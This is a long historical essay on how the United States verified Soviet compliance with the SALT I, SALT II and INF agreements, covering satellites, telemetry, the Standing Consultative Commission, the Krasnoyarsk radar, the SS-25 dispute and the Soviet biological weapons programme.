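President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither side could start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44, but only if they gave up older launchers in exchange.

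American planners first thought of limiting the missiles themselves. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, which would have required extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal, citing the inspections. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA analyst who helped prepare the talks, thought another reason was probably that the Soviet Union was behind and didn't want to negotiate from weakness. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the planners turned to launchers, the silos or tubes from which missiles are fired, around 1966 because national means could monitor launchers more easily. A missile can leave its factory in a closed railway car and sit in a warehouse, where a satellite can photograph only the roof.

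Limiting launchers left a large gap because it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. In the late 1960s both countries were working on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. A silo looks much the same from above whether its missile has one warhead or ten. SALT I limited neither MIRVs nor warheads, as the Department of Defense notes in its official history, and it left both sides free to modernise their existing weapons. Both sides then multiplied their warheads, which they could do without building new silos.

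The difficulty of seeing inside a missile was only part of the reason the talks did not ban MIRVs. The United States was ahead in MIRVs and began to deploy them in 1970. That year its negotiators offered to ban them, but only with on-site inspections that they had good reason to expect the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet counter-proposal would have banned production, which satellites could not monitor, while allowing the flight tests that the Soviet Union still needed. As with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, the limits of detection narrowed the options, and each government chose among them to suit its plans for its own weapons.

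### The rules that protected national means

Article XII of the ABM Treaty contains the verification rules, and Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats them almost word for word. According to the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each party must use the national technical means "at its disposal" in keeping with "generally recognized principles of international law". Neither party may interfere with the other's national means when they operate in that way, or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national means.

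The first paragraph implicitly made spying from space an accepted part of a treaty. The negotiators never defined "national technical means", and the American government did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until President Carter spoke of them in October 1978. The vague wording also hid a disagreement. According to Perry, Soviet negotiators distinguished permitted national means from espionage and gave the U-2 spy plane as an example of espionage. They didn't explain whether they objected to its flying through Soviet airspace or to the detail in its photographs. American satellites could match that detail by then, and the American delegation chose not to ask which they meant.

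The ban on interference ruled out blinding, jamming or destroying the other side's satellites. In 1975 American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was violating this ban with some kind of energy beam. The suspected beam was actually light from large gas fires along broken pipelines.

The ban on concealment applied only when the concealment was deliberate and impeded verification, and under Article V neither country had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so. Soviet concealment around missile programmes grew substantially during 1974. The United States judged that this concealment had not yet prevented verification but complained that it might if the pattern continued, and by early 1975 the growth appeared to have stopped. In 1977 American analysts saw a large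 net over a test silo. Soviet officials denied that the ban applied there but later removed the net.

The United States also had to change its own practices. Its crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep out the weather while they worked. From 1973 they used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, with four to twelve in place at any time. The Soviet Union complained that it could not see what was happening underneath. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate Soviet complaint about American compliance. In 1977 the Americans cut the size of the shelters by nearly half, and in May 1979 they stopped using them.

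The ABM Treaty restricted radars that guided interceptors but was meant to permit those that watched the other side's missile tests, and a powerful radar might do either. In an agreed statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the parties capped the power of large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, but exempted radars used for tracking objects in space or as national means of verification. The United States built a large phased-array radar on Shemya, an island at the western end of the Aleutians in Alaska. When the Soviet Union asked in 1975 whether it was part of a missile defence, the United States replied that it was for verification, space tracking and early warning. A radar's purpose is harder to determine from photographs than its size, and the Soviet Union later relied on the space-tracking exemption to defend its radar near Krasnoyarsk.

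The system was therefore unilateral only in that each side collected and judged the evidence itself, because it also depended on both sides keeping these promises. The promises were less intrusive than inspections would have been, since a government could keep them without showing anyone the inside of a missile. They were still concessions, and a state with no interest in the treaty would have had no reason to make them.

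### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with disputes. From 1973 it met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The commission could discuss compliance, "situations which may be considered ambiguous" and accidental interference with national means, and the parties could volunteer information to reassure each other. The American president decided which complaints to raise after intelligence and policy officials had studied the evidence.

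Much of the commission's work was to make compliance visible. In July 1974 it completed detailed procedures for destroying old launchers, which had to leave a launcher so damaged that repairing it would take longer than building a new one. Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, said the United States got about 80 percent of what it had asked for in these procedures. Satellites could then check the result because the two sides had agreed on what a destroyed silo should look like.

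The Soviet Union soon broke those procedures. By early 1976 it was due to dismantle 51 old launchers and had fallen behind on 41. Before the United States could raise the matter, Soviet officials admitted the delay and promised to finish by 1 June. They also agreed to an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. According to a 1979 State Department report, both conditions were met. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the work was not complete until October. Raymond McCrory of the CIA testified that the Soviet Union had missed the deadline but that he had no evidence it ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement. McCrory left that question to the lawyers. Graybeal called it the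 only clear violation he knew of and said it was a violation of procedure.

Other complaints were about what the text meant. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet Union had refused to define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced. National means had measured the missile well enough, but the definition was the Americans' own, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told a senator he was "not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets".

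By September 1979 the United States had raised eight issues in the commission. One concerned a Soviet air-defence radar. During 1973 and 1974 American analysts had observed that it appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles in tests, which might have been a step towards an illegal missile defence. The United States complained, and the activity soon stopped. Graybeal offered this as proof that the commission could handle sensitive evidence without exposing its sources, though the activity may have stopped because the Soviet Union had finished its tests.

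Critics outside the government judged Soviet compliance much more harshly. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had violated its agreements repeatedly and contemptuously. Graybeal replied that Laird had exaggerated and that he knew of no violation of the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement themselves. Graybeal had helped negotiate the agreements and had run the American side of the commission, so he was also defending his own record. But the executive branch gave the committee a classified history covering every case, and no official at the hearing challenged Graybeal's account of it.

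### SALT II and the counting of things nobody could see

Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set equal ceilings for both countries and, for the first time, limited the launchers that could hold missiles with MIRVs:

| What the limit covered | Maximum for each country |
|---|---|
| All launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles, and all heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
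| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 |

The treaty also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile and allowed each country only one new type of ICBM. Each side could partly verify these limits by observing the other's flight tests, but not from pictures of silos. A government that wants to rely on a missile has to test it, and in a test with MIRVs the last stage releases its warheads one after another. Radars such as the one on Shemya could track them as they approached the Soviet test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

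Telemetry revealed more, but it was hard to read because a missile transmits many measurements at once on separate channels. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016), an official history from the National Security Agency, explains that analysts of a foreign signal have to match it to a particular test, separate the channels, work out the coding, and then identify which measurement each unlabelled channel carries. By the 1970s the agency had a network of ground stations for this work, including one on Shemya, and the armed services collected signals from ships and aircraft.

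Acceleration readings can help an analyst count a missile's warheads because acceleration equals thrust divided by mass. If an analyst identifies the channel that reports the last stage's acceleration, and the reading jumps from 1.0 to 1.1 metres per second squared while the thrust stays the same, the mass must have fallen to 1.0/1.1 of its earlier value. That is a loss of about 9 percent, as expected if the stage had just released a warhead. The number of jumps suggests the number of warheads, and the size of each jump gives a clue to the weight of the warhead released.

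A country that observes a test still learns nothing about the missile in a particular silo. The negotiators solved this problem with rules about types. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. Every launcher of a type developed and tested for such missiles counted too, whatever it contained. If a country built 200 silos of such a design and filled 50 of them with single-warhead missiles, all 200 still counted, and the other side didn't need to look inside any. The owner had to accept that the count might be too high or build silos that looked different.

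American missiles raised this problem too. The United States had single-warhead Minuteman II missiles and Minuteman III missiles with MIRVs, and in November 1978 the Soviet Union complained that it could not tell their silos apart, especially with shelters over them. The United States gave up the shelters while settling that complaint.

Aircraft raised a similar difficulty, because an air force can use the same basic design for several jobs. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists lists the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev types as heavy bombers. But the Soviet Union also used Myasishchev aircraft as tankers to refuel other planes. An aircraft of a bomber type could be left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features, such as the lack of a bomb bay, that showed it could not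 do a heavy bomber's work. A different coat of paint would not be enough. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 Myasishchev tankers to meet this requirement.

The treaty's agreed data base, a shared list of weapon numbers, counted 2,283 American and 2,504 Soviet launchers and bombers. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250 of its own to reach the final ceiling. The Standing Consultative Commission was to keep the list up to date. American analysts already had their own estimates of Soviet forces, but an official Soviet figure committed the Soviet government to a number the analysts could check. It could also reveal disagreements over what to count before they led to accusations.

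These methods didn't work for some weapons. The two sides disagreed about whether a Soviet bomber known in the West as the Backfire could reach the United States, and they left it out of the treaty. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a statement that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year, according to a record published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979). A protocol to the treaty barred the deployment of mobile ICBM launchers through 1981, but it did not cover the mobile SS-20, whose range was too short to count as an ICBM.

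### The encryption dispute and the lost stations in Iran

A country testing a missile can easily encrypt its telemetry so that only its own engineers can read it, and during 1978 the Soviet Union encrypted much of the data from some of its tests. The United States wanted a rule against this. Soviet negotiators regarded telemetry as their own business, and the dispute became one of the last to hold up the treaty.

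As a compromise, a common understanding attached to Article XV let each party transmit telemetry in any way it liked, including in code, but prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever this "impedes verification of compliance". The treaty thus prohibited encryption only when the other side needed the data to verify compliance.

Only the United States knew which Soviet channels it needed for verification. If it complained that encryption on a certain channel prevented verification, it would reveal that it had been reading that channel and relied on it, but if it stayed silent, the encryption would continue. Arms control analysts call this the disclosure dilemma, in which a government that uses secret intelligence to accuse a violator may reveal how it obtained the intelligence. Perry had pointed out in 1977 that stopping a violation usually requires showing that one knows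 about it. Graybeal expected discussions of telemetry to be among the most dangerous the commission would have, because Soviet officials could use them to learn what American stations could intercept.

He nevertheless thought the vague wording was wise. A list of protected channels would have told the Soviet Union what mattered to American analysts, and he thought general language would make it easier to challenge Soviet practices later. The vagueness also helped the Soviet Union. Soviet encryption increased after 1979, and when American officials objected, Soviet officials asked which data the Americans were missing. The two governments did not resolve the question until the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. According to Bernard, that treaty restricted encryption and required each side to hand over tapes of its telemetry from certain missile tests.

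The United States lost two of its best listening stations in the Iranian revolution of early 1979. They were in northern Iran, near the main Soviet missile test centre in Kazakhstan. Distance mattered because a missile's radio signals travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves away beneath them. A receiver at distance *d* from the launch site can pick up a missile only above a height of about *d*²/2*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres. At 1,000 kilometres that height is about 80 kilometres, though a receiver on a mountain can detect the missile somewhat lower. From Shemya, thousands of kilometres to the east, the first part of the flight was below the horizon.

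The New York Times reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown said in April that the United States would need about a year to regain the ability to verify the treaty adequately, and until 1983 or 1984 to recover everything it had lost. He argued that a one-year gap would not be decisive. The lost stations had mainly helped to determine the features of new or modified missiles, and a Soviet programme to develop one would take years and involve tests that the Americans would have further chances to observe. The stations had not been used to count silos, which satellites could still do as well as before.

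The loss did weaken verification of the limit of one new type of ICBM. The treaty defined "new" largely by size. A modified missile remained the old type if its length, diameter, launch weight and throw-weight (the weight it could carry towards a target) changed by no more than 5 percent. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an attack on the treaty and on the Carter administration's honesty about it, argued that American measurements could be wrong by about 10 percent, so analysts might not be able to tell a permitted change from a prohibited one. This was a serious objection to the 5 percent rule but a much weaker one to the treaty as a whole, because a missile slightly larger than allowed would hardly change the balance between forces of more than 2,000 launchers and bombers each.

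### Adequate verification and the Senate

The Carter administration told the Senate that SALT II met the standard of adequate verification. In a paper on later arms control proposals, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an ability nobody could have. They graded the adequacy of verification by five levels of confidence, from high to very low, as Brown had explained in July 1979 testimony. A treaty could therefore contain some provisions that the United States monitored with high confidence and others that it monitored with much less.

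Supporters presented this as common sense. *SALT II*, an article from 1979, argued that the United States needed verification because it did not trust the Soviet Union, and that the purpose was to secure the benefits of Soviet compliance, with no judge available to punish every small breach. Graybeal pointed out that the standard depended on a person's view of nuclear war. Someone who thought a few surviving weapons would deter an attack could tolerate considerable uncertainty about Soviet forces, while someone who feared American missiles would not survive an attack would want to monitor every detail. He also asked whether SALT II had stretched American monitoring too far.

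Perry had already identified the weak points in the reasoning behind SALT I. In his account, American officials assumed that national means would supply conclusive evidence of a violation, and that the Soviet Union could not hide a build-up long enough to threaten the strategic balance. Soviet leaders who believed both things would not try to cheat. But a violator might gain something even if it was eventually caught, because a new weapon could be partly in place by the time the other side was certain. An ambiguous warning might also leave a democracy arguing about what it had seen. Perry expected this problem to get worse as weapons became easier to hide.

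The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the question in more depth than most participants in the debate could. Its report, *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States*, drew on visits to the negotiations in Geneva and on the records of the Standing Consultative Commission. In a statement preserved by the American Presidency Project, the White House welcomed the findings, which it interpreted as confirmation that the treaty was adequately verifiable. The committee's clearest conclusion was that the United States could monitor the weapons covered by the treaty better with it than without it, because without it the Soviet Union would be free to conceal much more.

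During 1979 doubts about verification began to fade in the Senate, but some senators had objections to the treaty that better satellites would not have resolved. Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* reported that Senator Barry Goldwater found the treaty adequately verifiable but still intended to vote against it. Kaiser's *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel* reported that Senator Henry Jackson pressed Brown because he believed the treaty did not give the United States forces equal to those of the Soviet Union.

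The full Senate never voted on SALT II. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The treaty was not in force, but each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did, and each went on counting the other's launchers from outside.

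## What national means missed or could not settle

Between 1984 and 1987 the Reagan administration sent Congress a series of reports accusing the Soviet Union of violating its arms control agreements. Soviet officials denied nearly all the accusations. But from 1989 on, Soviet and Russian officials admitted some violations and published figures they had kept secret, and a few scientists left the country and described their work. Their evidence makes it possible to compare what the United States believed at the time with what came out later.

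### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars, which detect approaching missiles, only along the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. A large radar deep inside the country could also track incoming warheads and help guide interceptors to them. Such radars take years to build, so a government planning an illegal nationwide missile defence would have to start with them. Each government could check the location and direction of the other's radars in satellite photographs. But the treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in space, and photographs do not show a radar's purpose.

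In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), it stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

The United States took a long time to find the radar. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, dates the Soviet government's approval of it to September 1979. Radars of this family had a receiving antenna 80 metres square and a separate transmitter of 30 by 40 metres. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that construction had been going on for several years before the satellite picture, and attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. Darkness cannot explain much of the delay, because the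 site is at about 58 degrees north, well south of the Arctic Circle. Still, the radar was years from completion in 1983 and never went into operation, so the United States found it in time by the standard of adequate verification.

American officials raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press article in the CIA's files. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking satellites, but many American officials thought it was meant to direct a nationwide missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1984 that the dispute was essentially about how to interpret intent. But the direction of the antenna was a strong clue to the radar's purpose. *Krasnoyarsk radar*, an analysis in the Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that this direction was poorly suited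 to tracking satellites and ideal for closing the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage.

Later Soviet evidence supports that reading. The arms control specialist Michael Krepon, using a book by two former Soviet negotiators, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk largely to save money, with space tracking as the cover story. A legal site, such as Norilsk in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. Podvig adds that the gap was not very dangerous, because the only American missiles that could have exploited it were on submarines in the Pacific and were not suited to destroying Soviet missiles in a first strike. The United States was right that the radar was illegal, but its suspicion that the radar was part of a nationwide defence has found little support.

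The Soviet government knew that its public explanation was weak. In a note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the ABM Treaty because it faced inward. The government continued its denials in public. Members of the US Congress toured the site in September 1987. In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That October it handed the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead, while the United States kept demanding its complete destruction.

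In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty and that the government would dismantle it. He implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership. Katayev's note shows that at least one official in Moscow had understood the problem almost three years earlier.

The admission came more than six years after the satellite picture, and better pictures would not have shortened the wait by much. According to Krepon, the radar stood in the way of a treaty on long-range weapons that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted and needed.

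### Whether the SS-25 was a new missile

During the SALT II talks, the Carter administration proposed banning new types of ICBM. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides settled on one new type each, according to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*. The Soviet Union named the SS-24, a large missile with several warheads, as its new type. In 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, a smaller missile that a truck could carry, and called it a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The SS-25 was legal only if its changes from the SS-13 stayed within the treaty's 5 percent limit.

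Gertz (1986) reported in the *Washington Times* that American intelligence had followed more than 20 test flights and estimated the SS-25's throw-weight at 50 percent above the SS-13's. President Reagan called the evidence "convincing" in the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 202* (1985), a secret order that set out the American findings. The Soviet government denied any violation. Some American analysts thought the missile might not count as a new type under the treaty's imprecise definition, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*.

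American engineers had examined neither of the two missiles they were comparing. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* put the uncertainty in estimates of missile volume at about 10 percent. If the throw-weight estimates were equally uncertain and their errors were independent, the ratio between the two missiles' throw-weights would be uncertain by about √(10² + 10²), or 14 percent. A real difference of 6 percent would break the rule but would be impossible to establish. A difference of 50 percent is much harder to attribute to errors in the estimates. If the estimate for the SS-25 was right, the Soviet claim could be true only if the SS-13's throw-weight was at least 43 percent greater than the Americans thought.

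Such an error was possible, since the SS-13 was an old missile and the Soviet Union encrypted much of the telemetry from the SS-25. Measuring missiles was slow even before heavy encryption. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in early 1973, and the United States needed about two years to measure it confidently enough to raise the matter.

The White House also argued that the SS-25 broke SALT II even if it was an existing type, because the treaty required a single warhead on such a missile to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. A missile able to carry 1,000 kilograms, for example, could not be tested with a single 300-kilogram warhead, because its owner might later add two more. The White House judged that the SS-25's warhead was too light to meet this rule. But this charge and the first both depended on the American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight, and both were weaker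 if that estimate was too high.

The Soviet Union later declared throw-weights of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25 under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. This increase of two thirds supports the American side, although the 1991 treaty had its own definition of throw-weight. The two governments did not settle the dispute at the time. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits, mainly because of Soviet violations, and in November it exceeded one by deploying another bomber with cruise missiles.

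### Whether the Soviet Union exceeded the SALT ceilings

The 1985 directive also accused the Soviet Union of breaching SALT II's central limit by having more than 2,504 missile launchers and bombers, the Soviet total when the treaty was signed. The treaty's lower ceiling had never taken effect, so the White House interpreted the Soviet promise to observe SALT II as a promise not to exceed that total.

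Gertz reported an American count of between 2,522 and 2,544, an excess of 18 to 40, or at most 1.6 percent. Even this small excess depended on how some Soviet bombers were classified, and neither side alleged a hidden force. *Arms experts fault report*, a New York Times story carried by the New Zealand news agency NZPA, reported that the Soviet Union had been dismantling old missile launchers and Myasishchev bombers, which the West called Bisons. Administration officials said the total was still slightly too high because they did not accept that some of the Bisons had become tankers.

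Nobody has established that the United States or the Soviet Union exceeded the launcher limits of the SALT I Interim Agreement. The Reagan administration's complaint about the agreement was that the Soviet Union had used buildings from dismantled SS-7 missile sites to support the SS-25. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the accusations under all ratified American-Soviet agreements with verification measures. He found that neither country is widely considered to have tried to keep strategic forces far above the permitted numbers.

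That good result does not show that national means would have caught a serious attempt to cheat. Baker calls the systems untested in this respect. He treats the absence of known attempts as some evidence that both governments believed the monitoring worked. The governments may also have had little reason to cheat, because SALT I let them add warheads legally.

### How many warheads the Soviet Union had

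A mistaken estimate of the Soviet stockpile shows how accurately outsiders could count stored weapons. It was not a failure to detect cheating, because no treaty of the period limited the total number of nuclear warheads.

In 1993 Viktor Mikhailov, the Russian minister of atomic energy, said that the Soviet stockpile had peaked in 1986 at 45,000 warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, this was 12,000 more than people generally believed. The common estimate was therefore about 33,000, which was 27 percent too low if Mikhailov was right. He also put Russia's stock of bomb-grade uranium at more than 1,200 tonnes, over twice the usual estimate.

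The 600 tonnes or more of uranium that outsiders had missed would, at 90 percent purity, have been enough for over 21,000 weapons. This assumes that a weapon needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. Baker explains that the IAEA uses this figure to plan its inspections.

Mikhailov's figure for warheads may itself be too high. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gave a peak of over 40,700 for the same year, which would make the old estimate about 19 percent too low. Both comparisons use the old public estimate, and the classified American estimates may have been better. Russian warhead numbers have remained uncertain since the Cold War, and estimates have not always seemed too low. *Atomic Accounting* (2012), from the British defence institute RUSI, argued that the usual estimates of Russia's short-range nuclear weapons might be much too high.

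A warhead is small enough to fit in an ordinary bunker and gives off far too little radiation for a satellite to detect. Analysts could count the missiles and bombers that carried warheads, but they had to estimate the number of other warheads from what they knew about factories and storage sites. If the superpowers had agreed to cut their warhead stockpiles by a quarter, an outside estimate that could be off by a quarter could not have shown whether the Soviet Union had made the cut. Stored missiles, such as the mobile SS-20, were similarly hard to count.

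### Biological weapons in civilian institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the states responsible for holding the treaty and its records, but soon after signing, it expanded its biological weapons programme through a new organisation called Biopreparat. Officially, Biopreparat developed vaccines and medicines. Many of its scientists did legitimate medical research, which gave its institutes a plausible reason to buy equipment and grow dangerous microbes.

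Unlike a missile silo, a fermenter, the heated tank in which technicians grow bacteria, can produce either a vaccine or a weapon. From above, a plant that makes biological weapons looks like a pharmaceutical factory. Weapons work may require high fences, animal houses and special ventilation, but so may research on dangerous diseases. A government also does not need to keep a large stockpile that satellites might find, because it can grow a small amount of a living agent into a large stock fairly quickly.

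The strongest early evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. Reports reached the West through emigrants some months later, and in March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government for an explanation. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. Anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible.

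In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. That year and the next, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families in the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from the military laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. This pattern disproved the tainted-meat explanation, because deaths from tainted meat would not have followed the wind direction. Satellites could not have supplied this evidence, which came from interviews, graves and weather records on the ground.

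American intelligence had detected the Soviet biological weapons programme. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, President Reagan (1987) told Congress that the Soviet Union maintained an illegal biological warfare capability. A secret directive of the same year, published in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, referred to continued activity at suspect facilities and to reports that the work might include new classes of agent. But Reagan acknowledged that the United States knew little about the advanced agents the programme might include.

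Defectors supplied much of what national means had missed. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a network far larger than Western governments had realised. American and British specialists visited four of the institutes in January 1991, but their hosts still denied that the work was for weapons. In 1992 Biopreparat's former deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States and became known as Ken Alibek. He said Biopreparat had employed some 30,000 people at about 40 sites. Some of his other claims remain in dispute, but the evidence for a very large illegal programme does not depend on them.

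The American reports contained a second charge about such weapons, that the Soviet Union had helped to attack people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan with fungal poisons. In the 1987 directive, the administration conceded that several studies of continuing reports had produced no positive results. Scientists found that the yellow spots witnesses had described were largely bee droppings, and nobody has confirmed that the attacks took place. Without a way to examine the evidence on site, the administration had made this doubtful charge as confidently as the first, which was accurate.

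### The record as a whole

For most of the other charges, the Reagan administration graded how sure it was. The verdicts below come from the White House directive of 1985 and Reagan's report of 1987:

| Charge against the Soviet Union | What analysts had to find out | American verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Building the Krasnoyarsk radar | Where a large building stood, which way it faced and what it was for | Violation |
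| Letting debris from underground tests cross the border | Whether radioactive particles had reached other countries | Violation |
| Making more than 30 Backfire bombers a year | How many large aircraft had left the factory | Evidently slightly exceeded until 1984 |
| Deploying the banned SS-16 mobile missile | Whether a movable missile was in service | Probable violation |
| Testing air-defence equipment for use against missiles | What the equipment was doing during tests | Probable violation |
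| Developing movable missile-defence components | How the military meant to deploy them | Ambiguous, a potential violation |
| Preparing missile-defence launchers for rapid reloading | How the launchers would operate in a war | Ambiguous |

The administration was generally more certain about things it could count, photograph or sample than about functions and plans. But its verdicts were also partly political. One American official told the New York Times that the 1985 report was an unbalanced "political document". Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of the US arms control agency, objected that it ignored how far the Soviet Union was complying. Even Kenneth Adelman, who ran the agency under Reagan, said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security.

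In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash like that of a nuclear explosion far to the south of Africa, but monitoring has not established whether it was a nuclear test. No government admitted to one, and Baker describes the evidence as mixed. He also found no clear violation of any test ban, and the disputes over the size of Soviet underground tests ended without proof of a violation.

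Baker's overall judgment is favourable but depends on the kind of system. For treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American-Soviet limits, and test bans, the strongest widely used verification system in each group has had no known major failure. For American-Soviet limits, those systems combined national means with inspections and exchanges of data. Baker thinks less can be learned from the agreements that relied on national means alone, because the accusations made under them were so ambiguous. He also points out that the public would not know about violations that governments kept secret. This limits any such review, though somewhat less since the Soviet system opened up after 1989. Soviet officials admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal, and defectors revealed how large the biological weapons programme was, but nobody has revealed a hidden force of silos or missile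 submarines.

The weaker verification systems did fail, including the IAEA's safeguards in Iraq. Negotiators designed those safeguards around declared nuclear plants, and some assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any secret ones. Iraq then ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and the outside world discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Intelligence agencies did better in North Korea, Syria and Iran. Baker credits their tips with mainly or entirely leading the IAEA to undeclared sites there, though in Syria the tip came after Israel had bombed the reactor.

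National means were good at finding and counting large objects with a single purpose, such as silos and missile submarines. They were much worse at determining the purpose of a radar, the contents of a bunker or the work inside a laboratory that also had civilian uses. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that this affects which agreements governments make, because a state that can observe only large weapons may be willing to negotiate only about those. SALT's numerical limits had a good record partly because negotiators had chosen to limit launchers on the grounds that satellites could count them. The Biological Weapons Convention covered weapons that satellites could not count, and the Soviet Union violated it for more than 15 years.

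## The INF Treaty of 1987 and the addition of inspections

In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile that could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres. It could hit targets throughout Europe but not most of the United States, so the SALT limits did not apply to it. Two years later NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe and to negotiate about such weapons at the same time. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both countries give up their land-based missiles of this kind, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a staff history of the talks. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as the first American missiles arrived. The talks resumed in March 1985, and on 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a ban on all ground-launched missiles with ranges of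 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

### Why satellites were not enough

Unlike a missile in a silo, the SS-20 was carried and launched by a large truck, so a launcher could move between one photograph and the next. American officials still trusted their count of launchers, which operated from fixed bases. In October 1985, when Gorbachev said he would dismantle some of them, a State Department official replied that the United States still counted 441 and had seen no reductions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts*.

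Missiles were much harder to count, because a country may own more missiles than launchers and keep the spares in storage. In November 1987, after a three-year study, the House Intelligence Committee reported that American surveillance could not monitor the large stocks of undeployed missiles that the new treaty would cover. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns* adds that the committee had "strong confidence" in the monitoring of deployed long-range missiles, including those on mobile launchers.

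The figures that the two governments exchanged that autumn show how large the gap was. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, gives these totals:

| Missiles declared as of 1 November 1987 | Deployed | Not deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, range 1,000 to 5,500 km | 470 | 356 |
| Soviet, range 500 to 1,000 km | 387 | 539 |
| American, range 1,000 to 5,500 km | 429 | 260 |
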